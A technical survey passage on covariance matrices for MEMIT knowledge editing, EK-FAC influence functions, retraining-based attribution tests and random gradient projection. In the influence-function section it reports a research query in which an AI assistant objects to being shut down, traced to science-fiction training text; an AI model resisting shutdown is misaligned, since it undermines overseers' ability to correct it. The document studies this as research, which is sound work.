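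For a single edit with key $k$, let $q = k^\top C^{-1}k$. The edit moves the output on that key by a fraction $q/(\lambda+q)$ of the requested change. If the key came from the same distribution as the sample text, $q$ would on average equal the width of the matrix, which is 16,384 for GPT-J, so a typical edit would make about half of the requested change at one layer. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, and later layers can make up some of the shortfall. If a small sample makes $C^{-1}$ too large, $q$ also rises, and the edit becomes stronger but preserves other outputs less well, much as if $\lambda$ were lower.

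### The cost of 44 million tokens

Meng and colleagues computed the covariance matrix from 100,000 Wikipedia texts. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put this at about 44 million tokens per edited layer. Computing these matrices on one A6000 GPU takes 36 hours for GPT-J, at six hours for each of its six edited layers, and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B. Once they had the matrices, Meng and colleagues needed 7.4 hours on the same type of GPU to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J.

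A forward pass through GPT-J takes about 12 billion operations per token, or $5.3 \times 10^{17}$ for 44 million tokens. Accumulating the matrix takes 268 million multiplications and as many additions per token, or $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations in total. For one layer, the accumulation is therefore about 4% of the arithmetic, and the forward pass is the rest. If the pass stops at the edited layer, the accumulation's share rises to about a quarter for layer 3, the earliest layer that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. The inversion again adds almost nothing.

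A single pass over the same sample can collect the covariance matrices for all six layers, since together they take up only 6.4 GB. This takes a fifth of the arithmetic of six full passes, or about an eleventh if the pass also stops after layer 8, the last layer edited.

Some software goes through the text again for each layer, stopping at that layer. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) estimates build times for Llama-3-8B-Instruct using such a program. On an A100 GPU, the first layer takes 34 minutes and the last takes 178. All 32 layers take about 56 hours, or 25 hours on the newer H200. But MEMIT edits only five layers of this model, and interpolating between the listed times gives about five hours for those layers on an A100 and a little over two on an H200.

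The estimates also suggest that accumulating the covariance takes longer than its operation count implies. Each additional layer adds about 4.6 minutes on the A100. Accumulating this model's covariance matrix, which is 14,336 wide, takes about as many operations as running one layer, so the first layer should take less than 10 minutes instead of the estimated 34. Loading the text and accumulating in 32-bit precision may explain much of the difference.

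### Rank and the smallest eigenvalues

Each token adds one outer product $kk^\top$ to the sum. An outer product has rank 1, so a sum of $N$ of them has rank at most $N$. A $d \times d$ matrix has an inverse only if its rank is $d$. The edited keys also contribute to the rank, so a single edit needs at least $d-1$ other tokens, which is 16,383 for GPT-J and 6,399 for GPT2-XL.

An invertible covariance estimate can still have a very inaccurate inverse. If a sample happens to contain too little variation in some direction, the estimated eigenvalue there is too small and the inverse is too large. In the two-input example, if the second input's average square were estimated as 0.01 instead of 1, its entry in the inverse would be 100 instead of 1. The edit could then change the weights on that input with almost no penalty.

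If the keys were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the estimated inverse would be too large on average by a factor of

$$\frac{N}{N-d-1}$$

This factor is about 2 when $N$ is twice the width and 1.11 when $N$ is ten times the width. With 44 million tokens and GPT-J's width, it is 1.0004. It is very large when $N$ is just above the minimum. Doubling $C^{-1}$ has the same effect on MEMIT as halving $\lambda$, which is a modest change. This simple model therefore predicts bad edits at the minimum and reasonable ones when $N$ is twice the width.

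Real tokens are not independent, because tokens in one article share a topic and common words recur with similar keys. Each additional token therefore adds less new information than an independent draw would. The 100,000 texts average 440 tokens each, so a sample with twice as many tokens as GPT-J's width would fill only about 75 of them.

The number of tokens needed also depends on how quickly the eigenvalues shrink and on how the matrix is used. If the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a few hundred independent tokens can estimate $C$ to within about 10% of its largest eigenvalue, whatever the width. If all 16,384 are equal, the same accuracy takes several million tokens. A fast decline helps with estimating the inverse only when damping (adding a small multiple of the identity) makes the smallest eigenvalues irrelevant. Without damping, the inverse depends most on those eigenvalues,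 which rounding errors can also distort.

### Editing with a thousandth of the tokens

Gupta and colleagues tested samples of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 times the width and called the result FastMEMIT. They measured how often the model preferred the new fact to the old one, how often it still did with a rephrased prompt, and how often facts about similar subjects stayed the same. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three percentages.

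| Tokens | GPT2-XL, single edits | GPT-J, single edits | GPT-J, batches of 1,024 | Llama-2-7B, single edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × width | 50.0 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 53.4 |
| 2 × width | 84.0 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 × width | 85.5 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 73.5 |
| 4 × width | 85.7 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 76.9 |
| 10 × width | 85.8 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 83.8 |
| 44 million | 83.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 79.0 |

At the minimum, single edits broke all three models, leaving their scores close to the 50% expected from chance. Large batches did somewhat better, perhaps because the edited keys add rank. The same happened with EMMET, a relative of MEMIT that requires the edited keys to produce exactly the requested outputs. On GPT2-XL, its score for single edits fell from 83.6 to 49.9 at the minimum and recovered to 82.6 at twice the width.

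For GPT-J, twice the width is about 32,800 tokens, less than 0.08% of the original sample. With batches of 16 or more edits, the scores were within about half a point of the full computation. With single edits, the small sample lowered the score by more than five points, almost all because facts about similar subjects stayed the same only 68% of the time, down from 80%. The loss looks smaller in the paper because it prints a score of 86.3 for the full computation, but the three percentages it lists have a harmonic mean of 90.9, the figure in the table above.

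The paper also gives the wrong figure in its example of three times the width for GPT2-XL. It gives 12,288 tokens, but three times 6,400 is 19,200. The 12,288 figure is three times 4,096, the width of a different model's residual stream. With 19,200 tokens, the saving is still more than a factor of 2,000.

The errors are consistent with a small sample acting like a lower $\lambda$. On GPT2-XL, with a sample size of twice the width, single edits succeeded more often than with the full sample (100% against 97%) and carried over better to rephrased prompts (92% against 87%), but they disturbed more of the similar facts. Meng and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they varied $\lambda$ directly.

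Llama-2-7B needed more tokens. At low multiples of the width and with small batches, the matrix sometimes had no inverse even though the number of tokens exceeded the width. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to correlated keys, and fixed it by adding a small regularisation term. With about 110,000 tokens, ten times the width, single edits scored higher than with the full sample. A lower effective $\lambda$ can't fully explain this, because similar facts were also better protected from the edits.

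Gupta and colleagues write that EMMET on Llama-2 stays within 95% of the full score at twice the width, but in their results it does so at only one of five batch sizes and reaches 92% to 94% at the other four.

Their general recommendation is ten times the width. For GPT-J, that is 164,000 tokens, which would take about 80 seconds per layer at the original speed instead of six hours. *AnyEdit++ (2026)*, a more recent editing method, still uses the default of 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

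Gupta and colleagues didn't test long sequences of edits or the effect of editing on general abilities such as reasoning. Both cases could require more tokens. An editor normally uses the same $C$ for every edit, so an error in it doesn't average out over a long sequence. If the sample missed a direction that matters for arithmetic, every edit may disturb that direction.

### Whitening needs a larger sample

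These results don't carry over directly to other uses of activation covariance. Whitening, used in LIB and in some methods for erasing a concept from activations, rescales every direction to the same variance. In MEMIT, $\lambda$ can compensate for a wrong overall scale, but whitening has no such constant.

If activations are independent and normally distributed, random matrix theory predicts that with twice as many samples as dimensions, the true standard deviations after whitening range from about 0.6 to 3.4 instead of all being 1. With ten times as many samples as dimensions, they range from 0.76 to 1.46, and with a hundred times as many, from 0.91 to 1.11. For GPT-2 small, a hundred times the width is 77,000 tokens. Correlated tokens would raise the number needed, but 51 million is probably far more than whitening needs.

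### The choice of text

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but not the structural error that comes from the choice of text. If MEMIT estimates $C$ from Wikipedia, it protects the directions that matter for encyclopedia articles, and adding more articles won't make it protect the directions that matter for mathematics or code.

In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-Instruct, whose training data is public, and compared a covariance matrix from Wikipedia with one from the model's actual pretraining mixture. With the pretraining mixture, accuracy after editing was 48.5% instead of 35.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 23.8% instead of 14.0% on a coding test. The edits themselves worked slightly less well with the pretraining mixture than with Wikipedia.

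Not all of this improvement comes from the subject matter, however. A third matrix, from the Wikipedia part of another collection, gave 23.2% on the coding test, almost as much as the full mixture. The two Wikipedia samples therefore differed by nine percentage points, so sampling or text preparation may also matter. On GSM8K, the second Wikipedia sample gave only 37.8%, so the evidence that the mixture helps is stronger for mathematics than for coding.

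The training data for most models isn't public, so Kwon and colleagues' method, MOIR, has the model generate the text, starting each sample from one random token. This takes about two hours per model. They tried it with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that allows changes only in directions where $C$ is nearly zero. After 20,000 edits, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 10.9% when $C$ was estimated from Wikipedia. None of these experiments varied the number of tokens, so a much shorter generation run might work just as well.

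The form of the text can also matter. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models (2026)* edits models that write by filling in masked words. Computing $C$ from randomly masked text, which resembles the input these models get in use, made edits carry over to rephrased prompts 2.6 percentage points more often than computing it from clean text.

### Editing without any sample

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that an editor changing several facts about one subject can replace $C$ with the identity matrix, which requires no tokens. Their reason is that $C^{-1}$ amplifies small differences between prompts. When they rephrased an edited statement as a question or instruction to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subject's key changed little, but part of the change was in directions with low variance. The layer's output moved by 26.1 on average, more than the 23.3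 that these edits could tolerate, but by only 17.4 with the identity matrix. Sampling error would make the problem worse, because it makes $C^{-1}$ even larger.

They consider $C$ redundant because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in their example, so an edit to one subject should barely affect another. This argument is reasonable for a few edits, but small overlaps can add up over thousands. The similarity between subjects is also weak evidence about tokens in code or mathematics, where Kwon and colleagues found the most damage.

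Eskandar and colleagues' method, LOKI, uses the weights instead of a sample. In Llama-3-8B, $W_0$ turns 14,336 inputs into 4,096 outputs, so its null space, the input directions it maps to zero, has at least 10,240 dimensions. LOKI restricts its edits to part of this space. The justification is that each gradient descent step adds multiples of the layer's current inputs to the rows of $W_0$, so if the weights started near zero, a direction that no training input used must still be in the null space.

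But this argument proves only that the null space of $W_0$ contains every unused direction. The null space can also contain directions in which ordinary text varies, and an edit there would change the output on that text. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent and inputs that stay roughly the same throughout training. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates needn't be combinations of the inputs.

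The evidence for LOKI is therefore mainly empirical. The weights' null space was closer than a random subspace to the one AlphaEdit computes from Wikipedia (a distance of 2.42 against 4.28 at layer 4 of Llama-3). In a test of 1,000 successive edits, adding the null-space restriction to a version of LOKI without its extra regularisation raised the score for preserving unrelated answers from 0.41 to 0.87. On another dataset, with 75 edits to GPT-J, LOKI scored 0.81 on this measure and AlphaEdit 0.97, so using a Wikipedia sample can still protect unrelated answers better.

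LOKI's speed advantage over MEMIT depends on the size of that sample. LOKI takes 17.6 seconds per edit on an H200, while the paper's figures imply about 11 seconds for MEMIT, plus a little over two hours to build the matrices. MEMIT would take less total time after about 1,200 edits. With a sample of ten times the width, building the matrices would take about half a minute, and MEMIT would take less total time after a handful of edits. However, after 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3, MEMIT's average score was zero even with the full sample, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit and 0.89 for LOKI.

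## EK-FAC: a structured covariance of gradients for influence functions

MEMIT inverts a second-moment matrix with 16,384 rows to edit GPT-J. Influence functions need the inverse of a matrix with one row for every parameter, or six billion rows for GPT-J. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made this feasible for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC represents each weight matrix's share of the large matrix with two small matrices, one of which is the second-moment matrix of inputs that MEMIT also uses.

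Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how sensitive an estimate is to single data points. Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017.

### Giving one example more weight

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$, the average loss over $N$ examples. Suppose one example $z_m$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, which moves the minimum to $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. The gradient at the new minimum is zero:

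$$\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon = 0$, that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The implicit function theorem guarantees that $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ exists and has this derivative, provided that $H$ has an inverse. For an output $f$, such as the log-probability of a completion, the chain rule then gives the influence of $z_m$:

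$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

Multiplying it by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the example, and multiplying it by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing the example.

A model with one parameter can learn the average of 100 numbers by minimising $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. If the average is 5 and someone adds the number 15, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient on the new number is −10, so the influence function predicts that $\theta$ will rise by 0.1. The true rise is 10/101, or 0.099.

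In larger models, the inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters change. A gradient along a direction where the loss is nearly flat can move the parameters a long way, while a gradient of the same size along a sharply curved direction barely moves them.

Evaluating the formula from the left takes much less computation, because the inverse is multiplied by the query's gradient only once per query. Each training example then requires only its own gradient and a dot product.

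### Why nobody inverts the exact matrix

The Hessian is too large to store even for one layer. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters. Its block of the Hessian has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which would need 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each.

Even with unlimited storage, we could not invert most networks' Hessians. In a network with ReLU neurons, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change the loss, so at a minimum of the loss the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues.

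Damping deals with flat directions by adding $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. A direction with curvature $c$ then gets the factor $1/(c+\lambda)$ instead of $1/c$, which is finite even when $c$ is zero. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. This reduces the contribution of a direction with average curvature by 9%, but it shrinks the contribution of a direction with a hundredth of that curvature by a factor of 11.

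Koh and Liang avoided forming the Hessian by using an iterative solver called LiSSA, which needs one Hessian-vector product per step. LiSSA can take thousands of steps to converge, and it has to start again for every query.

### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

EK-FAC takes four steps to produce a matrix that is easy to invert. The first three add structural error, and the fourth corrects part of it.

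The first step replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. The part it drops shrinks as the model's predictions on the training data approach the correct answers. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so adding damping always makes it invertible.

For a language model, $G$ is also the Fisher matrix, a second-moment matrix of gradients:

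$$G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g\,g^\top\bigr]$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a label sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the true next token instead would give a different matrix with worse properties. Researchers usually sample only one label per input, which adds a little sampling error.

The second step ignores correlations between the gradients of different weight matrices. This leaves one block for each weight matrix, and each block can be inverted separately. The influence of an example also becomes a sum over layers, so a researcher can see which layers contribute to it.

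The third step is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. At a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the input activations $a$ and the gradient $s$ at the layer's output. K-FAC treats the two as independent:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[aa^\top \otimes ss^\top\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}\bigl[aa^\top\bigr] \otimes \mathbb{E}\bigl[ss^\top\bigr] = A \otimes S$$

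The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix, so two matrices of width 4,096 can represent one of width 16.8 million. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. To apply this inverse to a gradient, one arranges the gradient as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

But activations and gradients are not independent. Suppose an input is 2 on a quarter of the tokens and 0 on the rest, and the output gradient is 2 on the same tokens and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the weight between them is 4 on a quarter of the tokens, so its mean square is 4. K-FAC multiplies the two separate mean squares, which are both 1, and gets 1. Without damping, any influence through this weight would be four times too large.

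The fourth step, the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC, partly repairs this error. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ but measures the mean square of the actual gradients along each one:

$$\Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(q_i^\top g)^2\bigr]$$

In the one-weight example, this gives the correct value of 4. In a full layer, the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

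The correction also helps with sequences, whose gradient is a sum over tokens. If the contributions of 512 tokens were identical, the second moment of their sum would be 512 times as large as if they were independent. For real gradient directions, this factor is between 1 and 512, perhaps near 512 for a topic that persists through a document and near 1 for grammar. Grosse and colleagues compute $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then measure $\Lambda$ on the gradients of whole sequences.

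For the weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the storage is:

| | Numbers stored | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.1 PB |
| K-FAC | 34 million | 134 MB |
| EK-FAC | 50 million | 201 MB |

EK-FAC therefore stores three numbers for each weight in a square weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, it stores 5.25 numbers per weight, because the larger of the two factors has four times as many entries as the weight matrix.

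### One-off costs and costs per query

Fitting EK-FAC takes a forward and a backward pass over a set of training text to accumulate $A$ and $S$, an eigendecomposition of each matrix, and a second pass to measure $\Lambda$. The fitting is done once per model.

Each query then needs one gradient and, for each weight matrix, four matrix multiplications with the stored eigenvectors. Two rotate the gradient into the eigenbasis, and two rotate it back. For the square matrix, this takes as much arithmetic as running 16,384 tokens through the layer. LiSSA would instead need thousands of Hessian-vector products.

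What remains is the gradient of every training example under consideration, which a naive implementation recomputes for each query.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* reports timings for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers. Fitting EK-FAC took 1.17 hours, and computing the influence scores took 3.6 seconds. Arnoldi iteration, another way to approximate the inverse, took about 120 times as long to compute the scores and gave poor estimates. Leaving out the attention layers reduced EK-FAC's scoring time by 26% but lowered its accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper concludes from this 14.5% relative drop that attention contributes only 14.5% of the total influence, but a drop in the accuracy score doesn't measure a share of influence.

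### Searching the training data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. They scored only the feed-forward weights, and for the largest language model they split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each to halve the memory these matrices required.

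They tried two ways of limiting the gradient computations. The first was to choose 10,000 training sequences per query with TF-IDF, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. This takes little compute but tends to miss sequences related to the query only by meaning.

The second was to compute each training gradient once and use it for many queries. The query gradients have to stay in memory for this, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each one to a matrix of rank 32, which for the 4,096 by 4,096 example is 64 times smaller. The compression hardly changed the scores, and it allowed hundreds of queries to share one pass over the data. (Later methods compress the training gradients as well, so that they can be stored.)

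With this second approach, they scored at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes up to $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations for the largest model, or about 150 days on one A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed. Scoring the full training set would have cost millions of dollars.

The sample was large enough to find strong examples. For most queries, Grosse and colleagues estimated that about five million random sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the ten best from TF-IDF. But they surely missed some more influential sequences, because the scores have a very heavy tail. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For three queries on the largest model, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, so the usual $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$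 rule wouldn't apply to an average of such scores.

One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences only shared phrases with the query, such as "continue existing". For the largest, they included a science fiction scene with a computer that doesn't want its crew to leave and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. No single sequence came close to explaining an output, which suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised these answers.

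### Retraining as the test

Grosse and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with actual retraining, which would have taken too much compute. Smaller studies use the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each, and retrain the model on each subset with several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. If $\tau_i$ is the score a method gives to example $i$, the LDS for a query is

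$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{\overline{f}(S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{M}\Bigr)$$

where $\overline{f}(S_j)$ is the retrained models' average output and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means that it did no better than chance. The score ignores the size of the predicted effects.

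Retraining is the reference because attribution to training data is supposed to predict the result of training on different data, and retraining produces that result directly. Leaving out half the data instead of one example makes the effect large enough to measure, but random seeds still add noise. If the variance in outputs is ten times as large between seeds as between subsets, averaging over ten seeds leaves as much noise as signal. A perfect method would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.91 for 50 seeds.

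### How much accurate curvature matters

A better approximation to the Hessian does not necessarily give better attributions, because the influence formula makes assumptions that neural networks violate. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained classifiers with a few thousand parameters on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the training time, depth and width. For each setting, they retrained 5,000 models, using 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data.

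More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did best, closely followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, then its exact blocks, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Each cell of the table gives an approximation's share of the total error in the curvature, then its share of the total loss of LDS, for networks with eight layers of width 16.

| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
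|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| One block per layer | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| EK-FAC instead of exact blocks | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| K-FAC's eigenvalues instead of EK-FAC's | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues cause most of its curvature error and most of its loss in attribution quality, but their results support the claim about curvature error better. The eigenvalues were the largest source of that error in six of the eight distinct settings and accounted for more than half of it in five. They never accounted for more than 46% of the loss in attribution quality, as measured by LDS, and were its largest source in only two settings.

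The eigenvalue correction is still worth making, since it recovered between 18% and 46% of the lost LDS with one extra pass over the data. After only ten epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused most of the loss in LDS, as one would expect while the model's predictions are still poor. Ignoring correlations between layers caused a larger share of the lost LDS in deeper networks, rising from 9% at one layer to 26% at eight. This could be a concern for language models with dozens of layers, but Hong and colleagues tested no transformers. They also discarded small eigenvalues instead of using damping, so the shares might differ when damping is used.

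The same experiments cast doubt on one argument for EK-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive a bound on EK-FAC's error that depends only on its eigenvalues, and conclude that it is more accurate than LiSSA for large models. The derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the correct eigenvectors, but Hong and colleagues found that the overlap between its leading eigenvectors and the correct ones declined markedly with depth.

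### Using EK-FAC as a starting point

LiSSA has the opposite weakness from EK-FAC: it makes no assumption about the structure of $G$, but it converges slowly. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two in a method called ASTRA. To find $u = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ for a query gradient $v$, it repeats the update

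$$u \leftarrow u - \alpha\,(\hat{G}+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[(\tilde{G}+\lambda I)\,u - v\bigr]$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the EK-FAC approximation and $\tilde{G}$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on a random batch of data. The bracket is zero, on average over batches, when $u$ is correct. Starting from zero with a step size $\alpha$ of 1, the first update gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later updates correct it. EK-FAC makes each step roughly the right length in every direction. LiSSA has to use one step size for all of them, and the most curved direction limits it.

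ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can need thousands. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. On a small convolutional network, ASTRA reached 0.6 with averaging, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. That gain is probably unusual, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutions. The largest model in these tests was GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 times to get the reference values.

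Averaging over seeds helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. This makes sense if EK-FAC makes similar structural errors on every model, since averaging would not remove them.

Wang and colleagues also found that low-curvature directions matter a lot, because the LDS fell when they kept only the directions with large eigenvalues. LiSSA converges last in the low-curvature directions, and stopping it after $J$ steps has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, that adds 0.01, which is a hundred times the damping of $10^{-4}$ in one of their experiments. Some of the poor results for influence functions in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from stopping the solver too soon.

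The paper describes the extra compute ASTRA needs per query as relatively small, but whether it is depends on how many queries share a pass over the training data. Suppose each of 200 steps uses a batch of 128 sequences, and each product with $\tilde{G}$ takes as much compute as two gradients. One query then needs about 51,000 gradients' worth of extra compute, which is 0.5% of the compute needed to score 10 million sequences. If 100 queries share one pass, scoring still takes 10 million gradients, but the extra compute rises to about half that amount.

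### Groups of examples

The LDS adds up the scores of individual examples, and so do most applications. But two near-duplicates can each look very useful although the second adds little once the model has seen the first. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for this. If $u_S$ is the sum of the vectors $H^{-1}\nabla L$ over a group $S$ and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the output, the estimated effect of removing the group becomes

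$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S$$

Adding examples instead of removing them changes the sign of the first term but not the second. In the model that learns an average, suppose the output of interest is a test loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-6)^2$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 5$. Two identical new examples would each raise $\theta$ by 0.5. The first-order estimate is that each reduces the loss by 0.5, so both together would reduce it by 1, making it negative. The new term adds back 0.5, which gives the correct reduction of 0.5.

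On six combinations of datasets and small models, this estimate matched retraining substantially better than the simple sum did. Heo and colleagues also used it to select training data for Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks. Selecting by ordinary influence scores did worse than selecting at random. A more accurate inverse Hessian wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the simple sum would still favour redundant examples.

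### Do influence functions answer the right question?

In 2021, Basu and colleagues reported that influence function estimates for deep networks often differ from the actual effect of removing an example and retraining. Critics took this as evidence that the method doesn't work outside simple models. The derivation does assume that the loss has a unique minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is true of large networks.

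Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the usual damped Gauss-Newton formula gives exactly the first-order response to a different change, in which one starts from the trained model and changes the weight on $z_m$ while penalising any change in the network's outputs on the training data and any movement of the parameters. They called this response the proximal Bregman response function. It is well defined even for a network far from a minimum. The damping strength $\lambda$ is part of its definition, since it sets the penalty for moving the parameters.

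Grosse and colleagues therefore tested EK-FAC against this response. On small models and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with it about as well as LiSSA's and better than plain dot products of gradients. This confirms that EK-FAC approximates the intended quantity, at least for the five queries they tried on the language model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends more generally that researchers separate the target of an attribution method from the approximation used to estimate it.

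The reply explains the disagreement, but the original question remains. Someone who wants to know whether a model trained without certain stories would still object to being shut down is asking about retraining. A local response may miss changes that build up over training, such as the formation of a new circuit, and Grosse and colleagues say they leave this gap unexamined. The LDS results show that influence functions partly predict the effects of retraining in small models, but a rank correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot unexplained.

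Part of the disagreement comes from randomness in training. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. If retraining on the same data can change an output more than removing an example does, a single retrained model is a poor test of the predicted effect of removal.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and studies how removing an example changes that distribution, which can involve more than a change in the average. In a small regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction the most. Removing another moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs, so averaging over seeds would have missed that point's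 importance.

They also proved, under some assumptions, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even if the loss isn't convex. This is a better reason than the original derivation to expect the formula to work in deep networks. Differentiating through the run tends to be more accurate, but it needs a Hessian-vector product at every training step. Each product takes as much compute as two gradients, so following a single example roughly triples the compute needed for training. Estimating a distribution means repeating that for many runs.

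## TRAK, LoGra and LoRIF: compressing gradients with random projections

With EK-FAC, most of the remaining computation for influence functions goes into the training examples' gradients, which are too large to store and reuse. Ran, Xie and colleagues calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) that for a model with 7 billion parameters, the 16-bit gradients of just 10,000 examples would fill about 140 terabytes. Researchers therefore compress each gradient before storing it, most often by random projection.

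### Random projection

A random projection multiplies a gradient $g$ by a random matrix $P$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is far smaller than the number of parameters, and keeps only the $m$ results. If the entries of $P$ are random signs divided by $\sqrt{m}$, the dot product of two projected gradients is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Pg)\cdot(Pg')\bigr] = g\cdot g'$$

This holds because products of different entries average to zero, as with the random signs in the Local Interaction Basis. Each row gives an unbiased estimate of the dot product, and the projected vectors combine $m$ of these estimates.

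For example, the gradients $g = (3, 1, -2, 0)$ and $g' = (1, 2, 1, 1)$ have a dot product of 3. Two rows of the projection matrix with signs (+, −, −, +) and (+, +, +, −) turn $g$ into (4, 2) and $g'$ into (−1, 3), before the division by $\sqrt{2}$. The products of corresponding entries are −4 and 6, so the estimated dot product is their average, 1. With only two rows, the estimate's standard deviation is about 6. For two long and nearly perpendicular gradients, projecting with $m$ rows gives a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in their cosine similarity, however many parameters the model has.

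The usual justification for the method is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. By this lemma, a random projection of any $n$ vectors to a dimension of order $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ keeps every pairwise distance within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ with high probability. For a million gradients and an error of 10%, a standard version of the bound gives about 12,000 dimensions. At two bytes per dimension, each projected gradient takes about 24 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model.

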